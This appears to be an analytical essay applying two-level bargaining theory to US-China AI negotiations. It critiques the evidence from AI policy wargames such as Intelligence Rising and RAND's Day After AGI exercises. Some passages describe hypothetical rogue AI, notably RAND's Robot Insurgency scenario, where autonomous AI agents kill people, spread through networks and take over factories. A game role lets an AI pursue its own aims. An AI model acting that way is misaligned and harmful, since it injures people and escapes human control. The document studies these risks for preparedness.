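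If Congress's minimum is 40, the president gains under one method but not the other. The range becomes 40 to 55, so the midpoint rises from 45 to 47.5, but the Nash solution stays at 45 because Congress would already have accepted that figure. Milner and Rosendorff used the Nash solution in an influential model of trade agreements in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (1997). Butler objects in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table* (2004) that real bargaining should involve some compromise that their version leaves out. Schelling's claim holds under either method when Congress's minimum is 50, but whether a modest constraint helps depends on how the two sides bargain.

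Milner and Rosendorff also found that, without elections, a negotiator can use a hawkish legislature to extract concessions only if it isn't too hawkish. The inspection example has a similar limit. If the companies have no veto, each point that Congress adds to its minimum raises the midpoint by half a point, until the minimum reaches 60. At 61, there is no deal. A president who encourages Congress to be stubborn therefore risks losing the deal for a slightly higher midpoint.

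When both negotiators face domestic constraints, the difference between those constraints affects the outcome. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that when one negotiator has a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the first does better than if neither were constrained, and the second does worse. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, found that constraints on both sides lead to relatively equitable outcomes. In the inspection example, if Congress insisted on at least 40 and the security ministry on at most 50, the midpoint would be 45, the same as with no constraints. Stricter limits on both sides can rule out any deal.

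In most of these models, the people who ratify an agreement compare it with having no agreement. Humphreys also allows them to reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one later. Suppose an American and a Chinese negotiator take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, with the Chinese negotiator going first. A dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now to the Chinese negotiator and 80 cents to the more impatient American. The American gets 29 cents. Now suppose Congress must approve the deal, receives a small part of the American share, and values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents. The American share rises to 66 cents, because the Chinese negotiator has to satisfy a Congress that is willing to wait. If Congress receives nothing from any deal, it has no reason to hold out, and its veto makes no difference.

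Humphreys finds that Schelling's claim holds very widely under these conditions, except when the negotiators are very impatient and the issue is hard to divide. Then both can lose. For example, the negotiators might disagree about how many training runs to inspect but both want to keep the results secret, while the legislature wants them published. In a hurry to finish, one negotiator wins the legislature's approval by agreeing to publish some results, and both negotiators end up with a deal they like less. But the model assumes that everyone prefers any deal to none, so it covers a Congress holding out for better terms but not a security ministry that would rather have no agreement than open more than 45 percent of training runs.

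If vetoes help, a leader might want to create one. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, found that a negotiator whose preferences are unclear to the foreign government won't give a veto to someone with extreme preferences, but would give one to a surprisingly wide range of other people. Giving someone a veto helps partly because it gives the foreign government information about what the negotiator wants. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, adds that the value of a constraint depends on whom the leader answers to, and that a president elected by the whole nation benefits from being constrained.

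### Promises a leader cannot keep

Putnam calls it voluntary defection when leaders break an agreement because they gain by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Involuntary defection happens when a leader wants to keep a promise but can't get it ratified. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of calculating import duties, but Congress failed to approve the change. In 1974, Congress passed a trade law that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future agreements to reassure America's partners.

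Putnam thinks the negotiators at Bonn worried more about involuntary than voluntary defection. They spent much of the negotiation discussing whether Carter could deliver what he promised. Germany and Japan also irreversibly carried out their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, which would have been foolish if cheating had been the main concern.

If both sides know exactly what Congress will accept, they won't sign an agreement that Congress will reject, though the talks may still fail. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, showed that if only the foreign government is uncertain, domestic constraints may or may not strengthen the negotiator, but they don't endanger ratification. Ratification is at risk when the negotiator also lacks information about politics at home.

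In the inspection example without the security ministry, suppose Congress's minimum is either 40 or 50, and neither leader knows which. China makes a single final offer. Offering 50 guarantees approval and leaves China 10 points below its limit of 60. Offering 40 leaves it 20 points below, but only if Congress approves. If China thinks there is a one in three chance that the minimum is 50, offering 40 is worth 13.3 points on average, so it offers 40. The president signs, and one time in three Congress rejects an agreement that both leaders wanted.

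The constraint still helps the president on average. If the president could decide alone, China would offer 30, the lowest acceptable figure, and the president would be no better off than with no agreement. With Congress involved, the president gets 40 two-thirds of the time. This matches Iida's finding that constrained negotiators may expect to do better even when ratification can fail.

A president who knows that Congress would accept 40 has an obvious incentive to claim that it would insist on 50. Putnam describes a more precise version of this tactic, in which a negotiator tries to show that the proposed deal is certain to pass and that anything slightly worse would probably fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, to Germany, and then explained his political problems to Schmidt in person. He persuaded Schmidt that he could not lift oil price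 controls at once but could do so by 1981. Diplomats from a well-established dictatorship find it harder to plead domestic opposition convincingly, so in the inspection example China's leader might struggle to prove that the security ministry's veto was real.

Foreign governments are often poor judges of such claims. Putnam reports that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries, and most American officials missed Schmidt's domestic maneuvering. Tarar found that when information is incomplete, the results can be the opposite of what Schelling's claim predicts. In one equilibrium, the two sides delay for so long that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained. In Milner and Rosendorff's model, an election also leaves the executive unsure what the legislature will want. Deeper divisions in government then make ratification more likely to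 fail and reduce the executive's influence over the foreign country.

These results support a narrower version of Schelling's claim. A domestic veto helps most when it blocks the concessions the other side wants, both sides know which terms it rules out, and a deal is still possible.

### Could a payoff table absorb domestic politics?

A defender of simpler models could reply that none of this requires modelling a separate domestic negotiation. If Congress will reject anything below 50, the modeller can set 50 as the minimum the United States will accept and still treat it as one player.

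That works if the domestic limits are known and don't change during the talks. Putnam accepts that an analyst could then work out the domestic game separately and use its results as inputs to the international one. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues did this in 1985 for the British–Chinese negotiations over Hong Kong. The approach also works when there is a known risk that the agreement will fail. The stag hunt can include a 40 percent chance that the Senate rejects an agreement in the same way as a 40 percent chance that the next president abandons it.

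A payoff table works much less well when negotiations change each side's limits. In the version of the inspection example that ended in no deal, the United States might offer to relax its restrictions on chip exports. Chinese officials who want the chips might then persuade the security ministry to accept inspections of up to 52 percent of training runs, and the two sides could agree on anything from 50 to 52 percent. A table drawn up before the talks would have shown that agreement was impossible. A modeller could list every possible offer and work out how each would change the ministry's position, but that would mean modelling Chinese domestic politics after all.

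In this example, the chips make the agreement more valuable to people at home. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, where an international deal creates an option that domestic politics could not have produced alone. Foreign pressure can also change minds directly, which he calls reverberation. One reluctant German came to support the 1978 stimulus after even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, backed it. Pressure can also backfire, which Putnam expects to happen more often when it comes from an adversary. Melnick and Smith (2023), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, add that the terms a government offers before an election can shape the political contest itself, so an agreement's terms may have helped elect the people who later decide whether to keep it.

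Changing the numbers in a payoff table can also hide why an agreement failed. Suppose the United States promises to open half of its training runs and opens none. The Chinese government sees the same breach whether the president chose to cheat or Congress blocked the agreement. Threatening to race in response might deter a president from cheating, but it won't help a president who has already lost the vote unless it also changes minds in Congress. A larger concession might win that vote, but it would reward a president who was cheating. Presidents also have a reason to blame Congress for their own choices.

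A negotiator who assigns the other state a single national payoff can also choose the wrong concession to offer. In the inspection example, a broad trade concession might be worth more to the United States than protection for its companies' trade secrets. But if the companies hold the deciding veto, the trade-secret protection is the one that gets the agreement approved. Putnam argues that concessions and threats work best when governments aim them at the people who might change sides. He considers how often governments do this a crucial test of whether the two-level approach explains negotiations better than treating each state as one player.

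## What did 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising show about domestic politics?

Intelligence Rising gives AI companies their own players, so governments have to bargain at home as well as abroad. The dice and the facilitator stand in for Congress, the courts and the voters. The people who ran the game between 2020 and 2024 still drew several conclusions about domestic politics, including that American elections disrupt long-term strategy and that China can take over its AI companies more easily than the United States can. The value of these conclusions depends on whether they came from the players or from the dice and the facilitator.

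### From eight characters to four teams

The idea for Intelligence Rising came from a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well", according to a web page of the same name by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. One of the participants, Shahar Avin, then worked with colleagues to develop free-form versions in which players could attempt almost anything.

In the eight-player version that Avin and colleagues published in 2020, each government and company had two characters with separate briefing sheets, so an American defense secretary could want something the president did not. Individual characters could also form alliances, and Avin and colleagues noticed that some of these were stable, such as those between heads of AI laboratories.

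In the later version, each state is a single team, usually of two or three people, that submits one set of actions. CSER describes them as playing elected officials and their AI advisers. Two more teams usually play an American and a Chinese technology company, such as Microsoft and Tencent, and a large group can add another company. Members of the American team can argue with each other, but their arguments affect the game only through the actions they choose. The game is therefore better suited to studying disputes between a government and a company than disputes between departments, which RAND's exercises show better.

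Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that early free-form games included more roles, but players who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it had few options and rarely changed the outcome. Congress can pass laws on AI, so by that test it should matter, but Intelligence Rising has no separate team for it.

A game usually has four to six turns, each lasting about half an hour and representing two years. According to the briefing slides for players, Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, each team takes two policy actions per turn, at least one of them public, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. A policy action can be almost anything, from a new law to a cyberattack. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together, handling secret ones privately, usually by rolling several six-sided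 dice and counting each five or six as a success. Each team also has a budget and ratings for military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power") and cyber power, which affect what it can do.

A team can win by safely developing AGI or an equivalent set of AI services. It can also win by keeping its budget or one of its powers three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or any team builds AI this advanced without enough safety work.

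Each turn covers two years, and the designers limited policy actions to two per turn to make attention scarce. An American president therefore gets four actions in a four-year term for everything from chip exports to re-election.

### What the facilitators recorded

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. All three had helped design the game, and they co-wrote the study. They completed a documentation form for only 17 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter of them, so at least about 15 games have neither.

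The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each of the three facilitators a summary of the forms from their own sessions. Each then separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines and ways in which running the game had changed their views, and the three met to group their answers into themes. Making the lists separately would have reduced their influence on one another during the study, but they had been exchanging lessons from their games for years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They also admit that, as designers and facilitators, they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

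The study mostly describes frequency in phrases such as "in most games" and "quite a few", so it is hard to tell whether a pattern appeared in 10 games or 30. Its findings are closer to the considered opinion of three experienced observers than to measurements from 43 sessions.

Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student groups, among others. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. At least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge of AI development or governance. That expertise should make the technological side of the story more realistic, but a player can have it without knowing how a president's staff would react to a bad opinion poll.

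### Nationalisation, elections and slow governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that full nationalisation of AI companies was acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often gave China an advantage. The game's rules account for much of the difference. American attempts to nationalise a company had to pass either the extra check representing opposition in Congress or a contest between the government's soft power and the company's, representing a legal challenge. The study describes no equivalent hurdle for China.

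Suppose an attempt at nationalisation has a 70 percent chance of success, and American teams must also pass an extra check with the same odds. A Chinese team would succeed in 70 percent of attempts and an American team in 49 percent, even if both played equally well. The extra check could also reduce the number of American attempts, because players who know about it have less reason to use one of their two actions on trying.

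American teams more often settled for a public–private partnership late in the game, and the company often kept the final say over whether to deploy its AI. The teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that Gruetzemacher and colleagues say effectively lets federal agencies take control of firms critical to national security. They suggest that companies' great wealth and influence protected them from it. A check that sets a company's soft power against the government's would automatically give powerful companies the same protection. The three facilitators differed somewhat in how they handled nationalisation, so some of the variation between games may reflect who ran them.

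Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that China generally had more success at home in working towards safe AI, largely because it could nationalise its companies most easily. Because that conclusion rests on this rule, it is only as sound as the designers' assumptions about Congress and the courts.

American elections in the game combined dice and human choices. The facilitator rolled for the result of a presidential election every two turns, which represent four years, the real interval between elections. The roll took into account events such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference or a weak economy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the United States was preoccupied with elections much of the time, and that American teams sometimes used their actions solely to win the next one.

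Because actions are limited, this preoccupation displaces much more policy work than it would in reality. A team that spends the turn before an election campaigning gives up half its policy actions for that presidential term. A real president can campaign while the Commerce Department keeps writing export rules.

The dice also determine how often the governing party changes. If each roll gave that party an even chance, three quarters of games with two elections would have at least one change of party. But the players decided what the new president would do, and most of the reported disruption came from those decisions. After a change of party, the American team often abandoned its earlier strategy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that changes from a Democratic to a Republican president were usually very damaging to trust and international agreements, and tended to end badly for the world.

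How badly things went depended on how the players portrayed the Republican president. The facilitators treat this variation as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do. But they also remark that even US citizens were not good at quickly switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, which could also explain the variation. After a real change of party, new people arrive with their own advisers and commitments. In the game, the same two or three people who have spent an hour building a strategy must suddenly play an administration of the other party. Some might exaggerate the change to show that someone else is in charge, while others might carry on much as before.

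Gruetzemacher told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* in 2025 that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was happening at the time. Many players in the games did expect a new president to break with the old one's agreements. But the games are weak evidence of how likely that is, because dice rolls determined when power changed and the players had trouble with the role.

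The contrast with China is even weaker evidence about domestic politics. The facilitators found that China behaved more consistently than the United States and was typically more responsible about catastrophic risk. They describe no mechanism that could remove China's leaders, so some of this consistency was built into the game. The Chinese teams' interest in safety, however, came from the players, who assigned researchers to it and raised it with American companies.

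The finding that governments reacted too slowly was also partly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. New AI products bring "concerns", which are harms the designers wrote in advance and states have to deal with. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and, according to the study, falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unresolved concerns and hostile actions between the United States and China. The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected in reality, but later found the pace surprisingly accurate.

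Governments mostly didn't act early. While companies pursued large-scale automation of jobs or the most advanced AI in the game, some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. Sometimes a team took strong action on safety early, then moved on to other goals. The rules left these choices to the players, so this part of the finding is better supported than the claim that companies outpace governments.

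The simulated governments were slow even though each consisted of a few people who had no other departments to consult, so their slowness is not evidence of bureaucratic friction. The facilitators blame a lack of inventiveness. Players often struggled to think of effective regulations, and the two-action limit left little room to try several. A real government employs many specialists who could suggest better policies and many officials who could block them. The game leaves out both, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

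### How companies dealt with their governments

American companies acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI capabilities until all safety research is complete, then advances them in secret. The rules made deception possible and potentially useful, because teams could hide actions and each had its own way to win. But Chinese companies could hide actions too, so secrecy alone cannot explain the difference. Chinese companies might have been more careful because they could easily be nationalised. Otherwise, the difference seems to come from how players expected the two kinds of company to behave.

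Company teams also spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, then cut corners as the race neared its end. No team in the 43 games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern. The facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game, so teams didn't go ahead simply because they hadn't thought of waiting. Many players also knew about the risks from their backgrounds.

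However, the end of the game gives them a reason to take the risk. Several teams often reached this level of AI on the final turn, when a team that waited would have no later chance to deploy. A real company would usually still exist after a six-month delay. The players may also have been relying on stereotypes. In the earlier version, Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about, but much less of what motivates the head of a technology company or AI laboratory.

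Companies could undermine international agreements too. In the few games where the players agreed to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply or defect. Usually at least one team with substantial AI research resources defected. Where companies had joined the agreement, one could break a promise that its government intended to keep, which Putnam would call involuntary defection. Asking privately may have encouraged defection by suggesting it to teams that hadn't considered it. The facilitator also told teams how easy defection would be, based on how much effort had gone into verification.

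The bargains over autonomous weapons came more from the players. American companies had more capacity for AI research than their government, so a US team that wanted these weapons had a reason to ask a company for help. The request often led to an argument inside the company team. Companies often opposed autonomous weapons, and some refused, but in quite a few games they agreed in exchange for government resources. Many times they did the research secretly under such a deal.

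These deals resemble the side-payments that Carter's White House offered to senators, except that the government is bargaining for a company's cooperation instead of a vote. The designers created the need for a bargain by giving the companies more researchers and including autonomous weapons among the available technologies. They left the players to decide what the government would offer and whether a company should accept, and different groups decided differently. Of the domestic findings, this one best shows what role-play can add to a payoff table.

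The players representing the Chinese government and its technology company also worked together without being told to. The facilitators introduced them as separate teams, but they spent most of their turns around the same table, planning their actions together. American government players, by contrast, spent the early turns trying to persuade companies to join forces with them.

This is good evidence of what the players believed about China, but much weaker evidence about China itself. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable playing Western roles. The facilitators doubt that this comfort made even the Western portrayals accurate. The starting positions may also have encouraged the Chinese teams to cooperate, because American companies had an advantage in AI talent and any two teams that start behind have a reason to pool their resources. Determining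 how closely Chinese ministries and companies work together would require evidence from China.

When the players merged the two teams, they also removed the main internal division that the game had given China. The American side still had elections, checks that represented Congress and the courts, and companies that kept secrets from the government. The games therefore often set a divided United States against a nearly unitary China, and neither the rules nor the players did much to test whether China would be divided too.

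## What happens when the players are members of one government?

In Intelligence Rising, one small team plays the American government. In RAND's two-hour Day After AGI exercises, all the players are members of that government, meeting as the Principals Committee. If the defense and commerce secretaries would fight over advanced AI, this format should show it.

The instructions make such a fight less likely. Smith and colleagues call the format "light roleplay". Players represent the interests and responsibilities of their position, but they don't have to stick to those interests or act like anyone who has held the job. Someone playing the commerce secretary who privately thinks AI could kill everyone can argue for closing American data centres.

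Players don't have to prepare. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and national politics is much as it is on the day of the session unless the scenario specifies otherwise. The players' fictional staffs offer them possible courses of action, which gives the designers some of the influence the chair had in the earlier voting example.

RAND designed these sessions to learn what players would need to work out in a crisis, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which response plans, or "playbooks", the government should write in advance. Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. Any evidence about friction between departments is a by-product, because the sessions were not designed to study it and the notetakers were mostly listening for other things.

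### A cyberattack of unknown origin

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and infrastructure such as water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

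In the first turn, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

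The scenario created the uncertainty by not identifying the culprit. It also had the government considering military options against the suspected states before the players spoke. The players' own judgement that the best responses were incompatible is more informative than the uncertainty.

They also looked for "no-regret" responses, Smith and colleagues' term for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A committee could recommend all of these without agreeing on the attacker. Disagreement about the cause of a crisis therefore need not stop a government from acting, although it may leave the most consequential choice unmade.

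Many of the players' plans depended on people who weren't represented in the game. In every run, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. They would have needed help from the companies that build and operate the machines, some of them foreign, and the government would have depended on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. Nobody played those companies, so no one could refuse to help, ask for compensation or take the government to court.

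### Did the players argue from their offices or their beliefs?

A dispute over China's guilt could come from the offices the players held in the exercise, or from what they believed as individuals. The groups were quite different from one another, as the report's breakdown of participants shows:

| Background | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
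| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 participants, 17 had worked in government and seven had been principals. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one of the 12 players in the third, most of whom were junior analysts. If years in a department teach people to argue for it, the fourth group should have divided along departmental lines more than the third. Smith and colleagues don't make this comparison. They report how many runs an issue came up in, which is more precise than the Intelligence Rising study's "in most games", but not which runs or the roles of the people who raised it.

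A small calculation shows why those details matter. Suppose the committee must either mobilise against China or cooperate with it. Cooperating with a guilty China would leave American forces unprepared, a loss of 2. Mobilising against an innocent China would let the AI agents spread while the two governments confront each other, also a loss of 2. An official who weighs the mistakes this way should favour mobilising only if China is more than 50 percent likely to be guilty. If the defense secretary puts the chance at 60 percent and the secretary of state puts it at 40, they will disagree because their beliefs differ.

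Suppose both of them put the chance at 40 percent, but the defense secretary, who would have to fight with the unprepared forces, counts the first mistake as 6 instead of 2. The defense secretary should recommend mobilising if the chance is above 25 percent (2/8), while the secretary of state's threshold is still 50 percent. They disagree again, this time because of their offices. Notes of only their recommendations would show the same disagreement in both cases.

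In the second turn, everyone learns who was responsible. Players in all four runs then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. This shift doesn't show whether beliefs or offices had divided the two officials before, because in the calculation both would favour cooperation in either case once the chance of Chinese guilt fell to zero. It does count against a cruder theory, in which defence officials want a confrontation whatever the evidence. That evidence is limited, though, because the threat had also become much worse and not every player necessarily called for cooperation.

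In two of the runs, players disagreed about what the public should do about the rogue AI. Some suggested something like civil defence, in which civilians might destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Players didn't reach a consensus in either run. The report doesn't link either argument to a role, though one might expect a homeland security official and an economic official to take these two sides.

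Some of the former principals also played positions they knew from experience. This should make their play more realistic, but the cause of a disagreement becomes harder to identify. A former Treasury official who plays the Treasury secretary and worries about financial panic could be following the role or a lifelong habit. To sharpen the discussion, the organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so even a careful comparison of the four groups would not isolate the effect of who was playing.

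### A race with a twelve-month deadline

The Two Moonshots scenario more closely resembles the race described by a payoff table. RAND ran it six times, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). US intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after passing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

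The players had to judge whether either claim was true, and then whether being first would give a country a lasting advantage. Players who took that possibility seriously were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI development but could make a crisis with China harder to control. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about the technology itself were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

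Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the shared cost of racing. The Two Moonshots players disagreed about the size of that cost and the value of winning, so a single set of American payoffs would have had to reflect only one group's view.

This is better evidence that beliefs influenced recommendations than anything in the Robot Insurgency report, because Predd and colleagues directly connect what players believed with what they recommended. But RAND's analysts read the notes from each scenario looking for judgements that the players' decisions depended on. Using that method, they would find differences of belief wherever they existed, but could easily miss a link between belief and office, for example if the players most worried about China were also the ones playing defence and intelligence officials. Players may also have chosen beliefs that suited their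 assigned office, or heard only the arguments that fitted it.

Some players wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures because they thought there was very little time. Their estimate of the time available depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing those procedures.

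The earlier example of five offices shows why a deadline has this effect. If each turn represents a month, five offices that approve a policy one after another take about seven months on average, which is most of the year China has given itself. If they review the policy at the same time and their approvals stand once given, the average wait is about two and a half months. A player who believes in the deadline has good reason to demand the faster procedure. Someone who expects AGI to spread gradually, with no great advantage to being first, has much less reason to give up reviews that might catch a mistake.

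But the players did not have to go through that procedure during the exercise. The Principals Committee could recommend energy deregulation or large investments in AI without drafting a rule or finding the money. Their wish to bypass the bureaucracy therefore shows how slow players expected it to be. People who have worked in government may well be good judges of that, but the exercise didn't separately measure the delay.

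Similarly, the American company in Two Moonshots was part of the briefing, so players could design a partnership with it but could not find out what it would demand in return. They discussed how to remove bottlenecks for AI firms, including by giving them access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a company team could accept government resources and then break its promise.

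### Pandemics, unemployment and national champions

The series has grown quickly. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people per two-hour session. The report on one scenario, Cyber Surprise, was still pending at the time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. More sessions should help separate players' personal views from the effects of their roles, but only if the organisers record both.

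*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set of committee exercises with published results. In ten sessions, 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI made biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them.

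The players also had to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. One would expect a health department, a commerce department and an intelligence agency to differ on this, perhaps more than on the identity of a cyberattacker. Shenk and colleagues present it as a judgement the players had to make rather than as a contest between departments. The highest-priority capability was better biological surveillance and early warning, which most departments could support because it requires none of them to give up anything important.

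Other games in the series are set outside the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In the second, players act as business and civil society leaders (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, 2026). In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets.

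This brings in the economic side of domestic politics, which players can easily neglect when they are dealing with cyberattacks and pandemics. But a warning about unemployment is only a forecast. To show how unemployment would change a state's AI policy, a game would also need voters, legislators or employers who could punish the government for ignoring it. In the five-office example, someone outside the executive would need a veto.

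Companies can also act on their own initiative. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* concludes from research literature, interviews and games that business and civil society are well placed to manage some of the risks. AI developers and cloud providers, for example, are closest to where the risks begin and could set up formal channels for escalating safety concerns. A company that detects a dangerous model early could spare a divided government months of argument, but it could also prolong the argument by playing down the danger, particularly if officials have no other source of information.

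*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time), for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Restricting FlowGPT would require the government to admit that its policy had failed and would damage a company it considered a strategic asset.

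The designers wrote this conflict of interest into the scenario, so the scenario cannot show how often governments face one. The conflict does make the cabinet's choice more realistic than a choice between safety and speed. Ministers had to rely on risk assessments they could not independently check, from a developer with reasons to understate the danger. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government then lost the leverage it had over a single national company.

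The European sessions also produced a delay during play, because the players had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The scenario created the ambiguity, but the delay came from the players' own debate rather than a die roll. All of them were senior policymakers who might have to settle the same question in office. They proposed agreeing on thresholds in advance, which could shorten the delay without taking away any department's right to object.

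CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of a full-day session in spring 2025 that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, hosted with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. People from government, universities and business explored a range of possible futures, and the session led to a recommendation that governments immediately begin to assess and address the most challenging ones. The session adds little about how departments would bargain, but it brought outside experts together, before a crisis, with the office that would have to coordinate those departments.

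### A committee that can't decide and a China that can't answer

The Principals Committee only advises the president. Even if the players in RAND's exercises end a session divided, a real president could still choose an option immediately, as Kennedy did when he overruled the ExCom. A split committee is therefore weak evidence that the United States would delay or compromise, but better evidence of the advice a president would receive, including the disagreements left to settle. The European cabinets are somewhat different, because ministers in countries such as Germany can make collective decisions themselves.

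The facilitator also has a different purpose from the official they play. A real National Security Advisor might want to give the president a clear recommendation or steer the committee towards a favoured policy, while RAND's facilitator is there to draw out responses and discussion. This suits research, but it probably brings out disagreements that a busy chair would cut short. The two-hour limit has the opposite effect, because it leaves departments no time to leak documents, lobby Congress or send a proposal back for another review.

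China appears in these exercises only as scenario text. In Two Moonshots, the Chinese Communist Party has already decided on a programme with a $200 billion budget and a 12-month deadline. The players hear their own side's doubts but never learn whether China's finance officials objected to the budget or its engineers thought the deadline was impossible. This could make Beijing look more determined than it would be, and add to the pressure to bypass procedures in Washington. The same players might have had a calmer meeting if their briefing had reported a dispute in Beijing over the deadline.

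The arrangement also can't test whether the two countries could agree. Robot Insurgency players wanted a back channel to China for use against a rogue AI, and some Two Moonshots players wanted an understanding about the race, but nobody could accept, refuse or ask for something in exchange on China's behalf. In Putnam's terms, the players explored part of the American win-set without finding out whether it overlapped with a Chinese one.

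Having someone play China solves only part of this problem. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise in which Democratic and Republican members of two House committees played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, the developers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent could respond to the Americans, but it represented the whole Chinese government as a single player. Doctrine and past operations also reflect decisions already made, so they are a poor guide to the disputes that preceded them.

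The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, runs an exercise with a broader range of players, with separate roles for the US president, the president's chief of staff, AI companies, China and the AI systems. The president can make a decision, the chief of staff can object to it, and a company can try to get around it. China can make or reject offers. The AI player can pursue its own aims, whereas in Robot Insurgency the designers decided everything the AI did.

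This makes the exercise better than RAND's at showing how an argument inside Washington affects events outside it. But it has fewer people to represent the departments, so a dispute between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department might never come up. The personalities of a few players also matter more. A capable, cautious player can make either country's executive capable and cautious, but playing both roles well doesn't make them equally realistic. The American president still has to deal with a chief of staff and several companies, whereas if one person speaks for all of China, that player can make a cautious choice without anyone else's consent.

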